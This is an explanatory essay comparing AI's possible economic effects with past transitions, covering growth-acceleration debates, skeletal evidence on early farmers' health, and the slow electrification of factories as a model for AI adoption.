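Ben Garfinkel objects that nobody knows how fast the ancient economy grew. His paper *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) examines the claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Newer archaeological data did not clearly show the pattern. When Garfinkel fitted the growth equation to population figures up to 1700, b came out between −0.2 and 0.5, which is consistent with no acceleration.

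Growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel thinks a one-off change explains the speed-up at least as well as a long-running trend. Forager populations may have grown mainly because humans were evolving, farming populations because they cleared land and improved their crops and animals, and industrial societies because they had fossil fuels and organised research. If so, a single curve through all three periods combines largely unrelated processes, and there is no reason to extend it into the future.

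Roodman had checked whether errors in the old figures mattered by raising them all and then lowering them all, with larger changes for older figures. The date at which his model reaches infinity moved only to 2043 or 2050. This check only partly addresses Garfinkel's worry that each figure may be wrong in a different way, because shifting them all in the same direction leaves the shape of the curve largely intact. However, Garfinkel was disputing the claim that b equals 1, and any positive b leads to a singularity. Roodman's estimate of 0.55 is only just outside the range that Garfinkel found.

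In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too poor to use but thought that this removed only one of several signs of acceleration. By his arithmetic, if growth was fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have meant 13,000-fold growth. Nobody thinks there was that much, so growth must have sped up. But if growth was only twofold between 0 and 1500, the same reasoning gives about 100-fold growth in the earlier period, which is believable. An error of this size in one ancient population estimate is enough to remove this evidence of acceleration.

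Christiano also objected that a series of separate modes fits the centuries after 1500 badly, even though it has about twice as many adjustable numbers as Roodman's model and so ought to fit better. He suspected that people believe in distinct revolutions because of the same historical guesswork that Garfinkel distrusts. Garfinkel replied that the figures after 1500 are unreliable too, and that crops from the Americas, such as potatoes and maize, caused a one-off rise in population at that time. Their conclusions were similar. Christiano's view from history alone was "maybe, maybe not", and Garfinkel called the two accounts "at least comparably plausible".

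People who disagree about the shape of past growth can still agree that a further acceleration is possible. Karnofsky had cited Roodman's projection, but he argued in *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, that his own case would hold even if Garfinkel were right. If new growth modes have appeared before, another could appear, though he admitted that this is a weaker argument than a continuing trend. Roodman adds that Hanson's modes would also lead to a singularity if each one kept arriving sooner and growing faster than the last.

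The slowdown since the middle of the twentieth century is a problem for both models. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rose with the size of the economy for most of history, fell far behind that trend in the twentieth century, and has slowed over the last 50 years. The economy doubled more than twice in those 50 years, as often as in about 2,000 years of farming. If growth depends on the size of the economy, those 50 years deserve a lot of weight, even though they are a tiny part of 12,000 years.

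### Whether AI would restart the acceleration

Tom Davidson gave one explanation for the slowdown in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on "explosive" growth, meaning more than 30% a year. For most of history, more ideas led to more output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. This loop broke around 1880 because people in richer countries began to have fewer children. Output per person in the leading economies has since grown at a steady 2% or so a year. AI that could replace workers and researchers would restore the loop, because a richer economy can build more machines even if it doesn't raise more children. Davidson found explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain, and thought stagnation plausible as well. At 30% a year, the economy would double in about two and a half years, which is far longer than Hanson's weeks.

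Economists have since concentrated on whether AI could restore the whole loop. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025) reviews models in which machines do essentially all work. It finds that fully automating production would be enough to speed up growth dramatically, since machines could then build more machines. The disagreement is mostly about what happens when machines do nearly all, but not all, of the work.

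Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, thinks the tasks AI cannot do would hold growth back. If AI can instantly do nine hours of a ten-hour project, the project still takes one hour, and improving the AI further at those nine hours of work saves no more time. Jones calls the remaining tasks weak links. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) found that in important parts of the American economy, the productivity of capital had grown at least five percentage points a year faster than the productivity of labour and general efficiency put together. Automation has helped mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. This supports both sides, because it means that automating more tasks would be valuable and that the tasks left to people would slow growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones concludes that growth will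 not accelerate until the vast majority of weak links are eliminated, and that people must still decide which hypothesis to test. OpenAI's reports on its own research describe much the same division of labour.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which research in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation, they fully automated software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, and output reached a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which reviews this literature, contrasts their result with several papers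 in which bottlenecks limit growth. The outcome therefore depends mainly on how quickly the last human tasks are automated, so starting the simulation with software research fully automated builds in part of the result.

The same argument applies within AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a test for whether automated research would speed itself up. Progress accelerates if doubling total research effort more than doubles the number of automated researchers that the available computing power can support. If the number less than doubles, progress slows because each round produces less than the next requires. AI's abilities must pass a similar test, and failing either test can eventually slow progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that people, computing power or data could each run short.

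Computing power has received the most attention because researchers need it to run experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated how easily AI companies can replace computing power with more research labour. In a version of the model that allows for the growing size of experiments, they can hardly do so, which means that millions of extra automated researchers would mostly be waiting for chips. But the paper warns that the result depends heavily on how one models research, and that the data are limited. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that abundant researchers would make much better use of scarce equipment, because they could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most useful experiments. That would help, but the returns can diminish quickly. In one of the paper's calculations, ten million times as many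 researchers raise the growth of technology from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

Most economists expect much less. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked experts for forecasts under different assumptions about AI. Even if AI progressed extremely rapidly by 2030, economists expected annual growth of only 3.5% by 2050, up from 2.4% in 2025, according to a summary in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Differences between the AI scenarios accounted for only 5.2% of the variation in forecasts, so the experts disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, not about how soon it would arrive.

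Other methods give a wide range of results. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe three scenarios. In the most modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer from investment in AI that long-term growth will average about 7% a year, with substantial risk. Output would then double every ten years, which would be an extraordinary boom but only about twice as fast as growth between 2000 and 2019. By comparison, the industrial economy grew at least 60 times as fast as the farming economy.

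### What two past transitions can show

The two past transitions show that the world's growth rate can change enormously. Steady growth over the past 150 years is not enough to rule out a third transition, because growth had been steady for much longer by 1700, before the Industrial Revolution. The past also gives some support to the idea that growth accelerates when an economy can turn its output into more of whatever produces ideas.

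The history of growth cannot provide a probability of a third transition, because the answer depends on how we measure time, and the historical record gives no basis for choosing a measure. Two transitions in about 12,000 years suggest a chance of less than 2% per century. But Christiano prefers to measure time in doublings of the economy. In Hanson's preferred model, the hunting and farming eras each lasted for eight or nine doublings, or slightly fewer. If the economy doubles every 19 years and a transition comes every eight doublings or so, the chance of one in the next century is about even.

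We also can't use the record to predict how fast the economy would grow in the next mode. Hanson was struck by how similar the past speed-ups were, but he had only three to compare, and he got one of those by comparing the growth of animals' brains with the growth of the human population. Nothing in the record shows how AI would affect growth by taking over both work and research, because people still did most of the work and all of the research after the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

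## What farming did to the people who took it up

Growth figures for the farming era mostly reflect population size rather than living standards. Writers who use farming to convey the size of AI rarely discuss this distinction. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), for example, credits farming with changing the nature of civilisation, but reports clear gains in health and economic well-being only for the Industrial Revolution. Many archaeologists think that farming made the average person less healthy, and some popular authors have called it a disaster.

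### More food and more people

An acre of crops feeds more people than an acre of forest, where edible plants grow far apart. In his 1987 essay *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race*, the American geographer Jared Diamond estimated that farmers live about 100 times as densely as foragers. But more food per acre need not mean more food per person. As the English economist Thomas Malthus explained in 1798, population tends to grow when there is more food, so the extra food is divided among more people.

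Suppose a valley provides foragers with 100 rations a year, where one ration is the amount of food per person at which births and deaths balance. The valley then supports 100 people. If farming raises output to 1,000 rations, those 100 people could have ten each. But better-fed parents raise more surviving children. If the population grows by 1% a year, it reaches 1,000 in about 230 years, and each person is back to one ration, the same as the foragers had.

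People can even end up worse off. Foragers who move camp have to carry their small children, so they tend to have them about four years apart, while settled mothers can have one every two years. The population then grows until hunger and illness raise deaths to match births. If growth stops when food falls to 0.8 of a ration per person, the valley holds 1,250 people, each eating less than a forager did.

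Suppose instead that one ration is still enough, but a ruling family of 20 takes a fifth of the harvest. Each member gets ten rations, and the remaining 800 rations feed 800 farmers. Average income is 22% higher than under foraging, although 800 of the valley's 820 people have gained nothing.

The example assumes that better technology came first and led to population growth. The economist Ester Boserup argued the reverse, that crowding pushed people to work the land harder. The two are hard to tell apart. *Malthusian assumptions, Boserupian response in models of the transitions to agriculture* (2011) describes a simulation in which innovation was fastest where population pressure was greatest, as Boserup would predict, even though technology drove population in the model.

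Whichever came first, the change was hard to reverse. Foraging would feed only 100 of the valley's 1,000 farmers, so the other 900 would have to leave or starve. Diamond asked how people "got trapped" by farming. Part of his answer was force, because farmers greatly outnumbered foragers and could drive them off the land. In *Sapiens*, the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari describes a gradual trap in which each generation planted a little more and raised a few more children. By the time life had become harder, nobody remembered living differently.

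### The evidence from skeletons

Diamond relied heavily on evidence from skeletons. One of his examples was a study of about 800 skeletons from burial mounds in the Illinois and Ohio river valleys, where intensive maize farming replaced foraging around AD 1150. The biologist Eric Pianka repeats the main figures in *Hunter-Gatherers*. The farmers had four times as much iron-deficiency anaemia and three times as many bone lesions from infection as the foragers before them, and their life expectancy at birth was 19 years instead of 26.

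Research elsewhere has mostly found similar effects. Defects in tooth enamel form when a child is ill or underfed. *Stress indicators in past Mesopotamian populations from the Hamrin Basin* cites a study in which the frequency of these defects along the Nile rose from about 40% to 70% when farming arrived. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* reports that adult height usually fell too, though a few studies found no decline or a small rise.

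Height is a useful measure because children who are hungry or often ill grow less. But it also depends on genes, and in Europe the farmers and the foragers were largely different people. Ancient DNA shows that farming arrived there with migrants whose ancestors came from Anatolia, in modern Turkey. *Ancient genomics* describes a farmer who lived in Sweden about 5,000 years ago and was genetically closer to southern Europeans than to three foragers from Sweden in the same period. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* reports that European foragers had more genetic variants for tallness than the early farmers. A fall in average height might therefore mean only that shorter people had moved in.

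Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, addressed this problem by studying both the bones and DNA of 167 adults who lived in Europe between about 38,000 and 2,400 years ago. They estimated each person's height from the long bones and calculated a genetic score from variants that affect height in modern Europeans. They then checked whether people in each period were taller or shorter than their scores predicted. After adjusting for these scores, early farmers were 3.82 cm shorter than the foragers before them. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. Heights then gradually recovered, and by the Iron Age people were 3.27 cm taller than the early farmers by the same measure.

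This is a fairer test than comparing heights alone, but the result is fragile. Only 23 of the 167 people lived before farming, and the genetic score explained only about 8% of the variation in height. When Marciniak and colleagues also allowed for overall ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.82 cm, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance 12% of the time. They consider this an overcorrection, because ancestry and the genetic score partly measure the same thing. They also cite an earlier study by Cox and colleagues of 1,159 skeletons from prehistoric Europe, which found that the last foragers and the first farmers had similar average heights. By contrast, *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) reports stunted growth followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery, based on 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast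 Europe.

Smaller bodies may be only partly a sign of poor health. In the central Mediterranean, bodies shrank while the population grew. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* suggests that some of the energy once used for growth may have gone into having more children.

### Whether the skeletons mislead

In 1992, James Wood and colleagues raised a broader objection, which archaeologists call the osteological paradox. A cemetery contains only people who died, and at any given age they were probably sicker than those who lived on. Bones also take time to react to disease, so a child who dies of an infection within a week leaves unmarked bones, while one who survives it for years may leave scarred ones. McFadden, Anderson and colleagues explain in *From Optimism to Opportunity* (2026) that a healthier population can therefore leave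 sicker-looking skeletons.

Ages at death can also mislead. A growing population has many children, so its cemeteries contain many children even if each child is as likely to survive as before. Some of the fall from 26 years to 19 in the American burial mounds may reflect extra births.

But this effect is probably too small to explain the general pattern. In Hanson's model, the farming population grew by 0.08% a year. In a population with such short lives, that growth would lower the average age at death by only about half a year. Lowering it by seven years would take growth of more than 1% a year. One village might grow that fast for a few generations, but the world's farmers could not have grown that fast for thousands of years.

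Researchers have also tested whether marks on bones are linked to poor health. McFadden and colleagues describe a study of Ancestral Puebloans in the American Southwest in which people with enamel defects tended to die younger. In another study, people whose skull lesions were still active had a higher risk of death than people with healed lesions or none. Anderson, Blackwell and colleagues found in *Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers* (2025) that such lesions predicted markers of immune function in adults.

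A defender of farming might say that foraging killed the smallest children, so only the taller ones grew up. But farming would then have had to save many children's lives, and child mortality seems to have been similar before and after it began, according to Karnofsky, in *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?*

The paradox is still a good reason not to read too much into any one sign. In Marciniak and colleagues' sample, 14 of the 18 early farmers whose skulls were complete enough to check had at least one mark of childhood stress, but so did 12 of the 13 people from the Bronze Age, when height had already recovered.

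The usual explanation for worse health is that crowding and livestock spread disease, but much of the direct evidence comes from long after farming began. *Paleopathology Meets Public Health*, a 2026 review, reports that diseases people catch from animals appear in ancient human DNA only from about 6,500 years ago and peak about 5,000 years ago. *Repeated plague infections across six generations of Neolithic Farmers* (Seersholm, Sjögren and colleagues, 2024) reports plague in Scandinavia around the time of that peak. *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia* reports that direct evidence that farming increased deaths from infection is scarce. Many viruses leave no DNA, so earlier epidemics may have gone undetected. Still, narrow diets and failed harvests may explain more of the first farmers' poor growth than animal diseases do.

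### Rulers, slaves and hours of work

Karnofsky, who had used farming as one of his two benchmarks for transformative AI, later guessed that it made life noticeably worse for the average person, more because of hierarchy and violence than because of health. He assumed that about three quarters of people before farming lived in mobile groups without much formal hierarchy. Farming moved most people into settled societies with powerful leaders, often with slavery, and perhaps with twice the rate of violent death. He found no clear gain in nutrition or child survival to offset these harms.

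Karnofsky says he could easily change his mind. Recent foragers have had a life expectancy of around 35 years, but some archaeological studies put the prehistoric figure closer to 20. If those studies are right, health may have been improving all along. Life before farming would also look worse if many foragers had already settled down. His summary table covers 16 aspects of life between the rise of farming and 1800, and he marks half of them as unknown, including mental health and job satisfaction.

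In *Against the Grain* (2017), the political scientist James C. Scott traces the hierarchy to cereals. Wheat and barley ripen above ground at a predictable time and keep for months, so a tax collector can see the crop, measure it and carry it away. In Scott's account, early states relied heavily on forced labour, and their subjects often ran away. *The Origin of the State* (Mayshar and colleagues, 2021) makes the related argument that fertile land doesn't explain why rulers appeared, because under Malthus's assumptions better harvests alone produce more people and no lasting surplus. The paper found that dependence on cereals led to hierarchy, while productive land had no similar effect.

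Much of Scott's evidence comes from Mesopotamia, where the first states appeared more than 4,000 years after the first crops. Only the distant descendants of the first farmers there lived under kings. Hierarchy could also arise without farming. Some foragers on the Pacific coast of North America had social ranks and owned slaves, but they lived in permanent villages and stored food, so storage may have mattered more to hierarchy than farming did.

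Harari called the agricultural revolution "history's biggest fraud" because, he wrote, the average farmer worked harder and ate worse than the average forager. Laudan (2016) objects that the claim about work rests on a limited number of studies. The comparison also depends on what counts as work, since cracking nuts and grinding seeds can take as long as gathering them. Harari has some support from *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health*, which reports that among the Agta of the Philippines, who both forage and farm, those who farm more have less leisure. But recent foragers mostly live on land that nobody else wanted, so they are an uncertain guide to how people lived 12,000 years ago.

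### Farming as a warning about AI

The newsletter Slow Boring points out that optimism about new technology usually rests on the last 250 years. The record looks less reassuring if we include farming. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, a post on an online forum, argues that the shifts to farming and to industry each harmed most of the people who lived through them, though later generations gained. The post gives odds of 2 to 1 that even if AI has turned out fairly well by 2040, people will widely agree that it was clearly harmful for a time.

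The author accepts that two cases are a weak basis for a forecast, and admits to finding further examples by asking ChatGPT a leading question. The author also claims that farming greatly worsened health for about ten thousand years, which doesn't fit the recovery in height that Marciniak and Macintosh found. The post's distinction between kinds of technology is more useful. Vaccines and sanitation act directly on health, so they helped people immediately. Technologies that change production or coordination tend to benefit the powerful, sometimes at everyone else's expense.

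Some writers emphasize that nobody chose the outcome. In the Irish Examiner's *Could AI be as transformative as the emergence of agriculture?*, the environmental campaigner Tony Lowes writes, "Our ancestors did not vote for inequality, disease, and landlords". He fears that AI's owners will take most of the gains from higher productivity, much as the valley's ruling family did, and wants Ireland to use those gains for shorter working hours and retraining.

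Some comparisons of AI with farming aren't meant as warnings. *Information Farming* (2026) likens searching for information to foraging and using generative AI to farming. It mentions that farming led to hierarchies, but its comparison is about how people get information and doesn't depend on whether farmers were better off.

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the median person's health and welfare probably fell after farming began. He argued that technology only gives people new options, and that military and economic competition forces them to adopt even those that make them worse off. His main example is Japan, whose rulers gave up firearms for roughly 200 years. In 1853, Americans arrived in steamships armed with cannon and demanded trade, and Japan soon had to modernise.

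Dafoe had already applied this reasoning to AI in *AI Governance* (2020), under the name "value erosion". When a human value gets in the way of competitive performance, intense competition rewards those who sacrifice the value. Morgan MacInnes and co-authors examined how such pressure shapes states in *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024).

Ancient DNA from Europe fits Dafoe's account, because farmers did largely replace foragers there. It can't show how much of this was due to fighting and how much to farmers having more children. But the argument about AI depends on whether companies and countries that hold back from using AI fall behind those that don't, which researchers can study directly. It doesn't depend on how farmers replaced foragers, or on how much shorter early farmers became.

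### Differences between farming and AI

Farming took millennia to spread, so few people could compare life before and after it. AI is spreading within a single working life, so people who dislike its effects will remember what came before. They will also have less time to adapt than early farming populations did in Europe, where people took thousands of years to regain the height they lost after taking up farming.

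Nobody planned the agricultural revolution. The people who changed wild wheat by harvesting and replanting it didn't know what would follow. The most advanced AI is built on purpose by a small number of companies, and governments know who they are. This makes Lowes's hope of steering the change more realistic than it would have been in 9000 BC, though competition may still limit what any one company or government is willing to do.

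The Malthusian trap would also work differently. Richer people no longer have more children, so the trap would have to come from machines multiplying. Dafoe cites Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which imagines machine workers who displace humans from the economy and multiply until they live at subsistence level. In the valley, this would be like newcomers arriving who eat no grain but can outbid the farmers for land.

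The most important difference between farming and AI is that farming still needed people to do the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states have served people fairly well partly because they depended on human labour. About 60% of American national income still goes to workers. Even brutal societies relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. AI that replaced most human labour would end this dependence. People might still live well from investments or public payments, but a government that taxed AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to listen to them. Rulers needed farmers for food however badly they treated them, so the history of farming is too reassuring a guide to AI in this respect.

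## The Industrial Revolution and electricity as models of slow change

Economists looking for a precedent for AI usually choose steam power or electricity over farming. Steam and electricity changed nearly every trade, and enough records of factories, wages and prices survive for historians to follow the change decade by decade. Those records show long delays between an invention and the gains from it. People who expect AI to change the economy slowly base much of their case on these delays.

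### Why general-purpose technologies are slow

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the term "general-purpose technology" its standard definition in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, a 1992 working paper published in 1995. They named the steam engine and the electric motor as likely past examples, and computers as a likely present one. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) gives the example of a better bread oven, which does not qualify because it helps hardly anyone but bakers.

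A general-purpose technology is widely used, improves steadily, and makes research and development more productive in the industries that use it. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call this last property "innovational complementarities", and it helps explain the delays. An electric motor has little use until somebody designs a lathe or a factory around it. Designers have little reason to start while motors are expensive and unreliable, and motor makers have little reason to improve them while few customers know what to do with them. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that if the two sides only buy and sell at arm's length, there will be too little innovation and it will come too late.

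### Electricity in American factories

The best-known example comes from Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford. In 1990, when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity, his paper *The Dynamo & the Computer* responded with the history of electricity. Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet in 1899, electric lighting reached only 3% of American homes, and electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. In History News Network's retelling of the argument, a thoughtful observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

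The table covers American factories over the next 30 years. The shares come from dividing the horsepower figures that Atack and Bateman compiled in *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory horsepower | Share of motor power running on bought electricity | Horsepower per 100 production workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 37% | 218 |
| 1904 | 12% | 28% | 252 |
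| 1909 | 25% | 36% | 288 |
| 1914 | 39% | 44% | 326 |
| 1919 | 55% | 57% | 333 |
| 1925 | 73% | 60% | 437 |
| 1929 | 82% | 64% | 491 |

Devine (1983) puts the 1929 share slightly lower, at about 78%, only 45 years after a factory first used a motor. Devine describes the switch from steam as perhaps the fastest and most complete of all changes in energy use, yet it still took two generations of managers.

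Part of the delay came from a lack of investment outside the factories. In 1904, factories generated nearly three quarters of the electricity for their motors, and they did not buy more than they generated until the second half of the 1910s. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, attributes delays in adoption to the need for better electricity transmission and better financial markets.

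According to *How They Won the Market* (Wengenroth, 1993), early electric motors also could hardly compete with steam engines on energy costs, so their supporters had to find something that steam could not easily do. They first hoped that small motors would revive craft workshops and break the hold of big industry. Instead, the largest gains came from redesigning big factories, which few people had expected.

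In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts, all running at the same speed, carried power from the shafts to the machines. Owners stacked the machines on several floors to keep them close to the engine, so the buildings had to be strong enough to carry the weight. Many owners began by replacing the engine with one big motor and keeping the shafts, which changed very little. Later they gave each group of machines a motor, and eventually each machine its own. Factories then no longer needed the shafts and belts, so they could occupy a single floor in a lighter building, with the machines arranged in the order of the work. Workers could also stop one machine without stopping the rest.

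Engineers were already discussing these advantages around 1900. But an owner whose old building still worked had no reason to pull it down, so industries that were building new plants anyway tended to change first.

The gains showed up in the statistics after the First World War. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, link a marked acceleration in American manufacturing productivity to the redesigned factory, which needed less fixed capital and produced more per worker. Productivity grew faster in the 1920s than in the 1910s in 13 of 14 major groups of industries. The exception was transportation equipment, where growth had already been unusually fast in the 1910s. We would expect a gain this broad from a general-purpose technology, but electricity was not the only cause. Immigration fell sharply after 1914, and scarcer labour gave employers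 another reason to mechanise.

David argued that computers in 1990 were about where electricity had been in 1900. American productivity growth did speed up in the second half of the 1990s, which seemed to prove him right, but it slowed again after about 2004. The economists Jovanovic and Rousseau had predicted that growth in the first half of the twenty-first century would be higher than in the 1950s and 1960s, while the economist Robert Gordon thought that information technology did not measure up to electricity. American output grew by about 4% a year in the 1950s and 1960s and has grown by about 2% a year since 2000, so Gordon has been closer so far. Applying David's argument to AI is risky for this reason, because a believer can always explain missing gains by saying that it is too early.

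### Steam was slower still

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated in 2004 that steam added almost nothing to the growth of British output per worker before 1830, and that its largest contribution came after 1850, when better high-pressure engines made steam power much cheaper. In the United States, a century after Watt's patent, factories had almost as much water power (1.13 million horsepower) as steam power (1.22 million).

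Kishtainy credits steam with making the first Industrial Revolution economically significant. If Crafts is right, this is true only of its later decades. Water wheels drove many early cotton mills, and growth in those years owed more to spinning machines and other inventions than to steam engines. This makes the Industrial Revolution a weaker model for AI than the electrified factory, because it is unclear which invention's delay we should measure.

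### Who gained first in Britain

British workers waited decades for their share of the gains from industrialization. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named the delay after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, but the average real wage (adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. If wages had kept up, a worker in 1840 would have earned about 30% more. Wages began to catch up only after 1840, when most people who had been adults in 1780 were dead. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Over the whole 120 years, output per worker grew about 2.8-fold and real wages 2.5-fold, so wages nearly caught up.

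| Period | Output per worker, growth per year | Real wage, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth, while the share going to profits rose from 20% to over 40%. The rate of profit on capital rose from about 10% to more than 20%.

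Allen explains both the stagnation of wages and their later rise with one model. Output is Y = f(AL, K, T), where L is the number of workers, K is capital such as machines and buildings, T is land, and A measures how much each worker can get done. Inventions raise A, and since A multiplies L, this is like suddenly adding workers without adding machines. Capital becomes scarce, so its owners earn more while wages stagnate. In the model, savings come from the income of property owners, so higher profits pay for more investment. Once there are enough machines for the workers, wages rise along with output. Inequality was therefore part of the process that eventually raised wages, although some workers did not live to see the increase.

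Other historians dispute almost every part of this. Gregory Clark believes that wages grew faster, and output more slowly, than in Allen's figures, which would make workers the winners. Allen finds neither revision convincing. Others blame the stagnation of wages on bad luck, such as poor harvests, the Napoleonic Wars, and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, 2025) attributes it to rapid growth in the number of workers.

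*Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020) is the most damaging reply. Crafts agrees that output per worker grew faster than what wages could buy. But he finds that wages grew about as fast as output per worker when measured against the prices of what workers produced, and that labour's share of income changed little. A weaver's pay might buy 20% more cloth but no more bread, because bread had become more expensive relative to cloth. In that case, employers were not keeping the gains from new machines.

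Crafts's figures also show a smaller gap between growth in wages and growth in output per worker. ITIF (2020), an American think tank that favours new technology, reports from his paper that wages rose by 12% and output per worker by 16% between 1770 and 1820, and stresses that both increases were small. Output per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year between 1770 and 1830, so there was little extra output to share. Allen finds a larger gap partly because he includes the 1820s and 1830s, when output grew faster.

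The period is reasonable evidence that wages can stagnate for decades during an industrial transition, but weaker evidence that technology was the cause. Electrification in North Carolina fits a milder version of Allen's account. Average wages in the state rose as plants electrified, but skilled workers gained more than others, and labour's share of income fell.

The explanations lead to different expectations about AI. If Allen is right, AI systems that work like extra employees would make chips and data centres scarce, and the owners of that capital would gain first. Bouscasse's explanation could imply the same outcome. Human populations now grow slowly, but software workers would add to the supply of labour much faster than births ever did. If expensive food was the cause, there is no particular reason to expect a repeat with AI.

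### AI as normal technology

The most influential version of the electricity comparison is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" even for technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

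They divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products. Adoption is the decision by a person or a firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider change in organisations, laws and habits that makes the product worthwhile. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan lists what slows each stage. Researchers concentrate on fashionable ideas, products have to be reliable as well as capable, users need time to learn, and organisations are slow to change. He uses factory electrification as an example of slow organisational change.

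The early stages also advance partly through feedback from the later ones, as Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains in its discussion of the essay. Self-driving cars, for example, had to drive on real roads to improve, and safety limited how many could do so at each step, so their development took about two decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from decisions in which mistakes can do serious harm. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behavior, for purposes such as setting insurance rates or estimating the risk of crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One newer tool, meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, missed two thirds of cases. Such caution also has a benefit, because the frictions that hold back the gains from AI hold back its harms too, as the newsletter arpitrage notes.

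In a later guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, the two complain that people confuse access with use. Almost a year after ChatGPT began offering models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. They also explain that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept one without the other. The history of electricity supports only the economic argument, because the 40 years factory owners took to rearrange their machines don't indicate whether people could control a superintelligence.

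By November 2026 their emphasis had shifted. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) sort opinions by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks. They say that many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's harshest critics take only AI's power seriously, while people who want to protect existing institutions from disruption take only the bottlenecks seriously. The "missing quadrant" is for people who take both seriously, and the three have founded a research organisation, STABL, to work in it.

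Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. One side predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and the other replies that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials but want to ask next whether drug testing could become faster, for example by doing more of it in computer simulations. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. But if bottlenecks can be removed, the pace depends partly on whether reformers succeed, so forty years is not a fixed timescale. They also now plan to measure how far AI can automate AI research, which the 2025 essay covered briefly.

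### Where AI differs from a dynamo

Electricity needed wires to every building, whereas AI reaches people through phones and computers they already own. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, which also produced the forecast *AI 2027*, argues that this lets AI bypass institutions altogether. A hospital committee can spend years considering a sepsis tool, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot at any time. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and a survey in which use of AI among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It concludes that the boldest users will determine how fast AI spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious.

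The figures are less reliable than they look. The normal-technology guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors used AI for help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The gap between 12% and 76% suggests that the surveys asked different questions of different doctors. The argument about access is still sound, but limited. Chatbot users face nothing close to the wait for power lines and loans in North Carolina, but they do face an equivalent of the wait for redesigned factories, which was probably longer.

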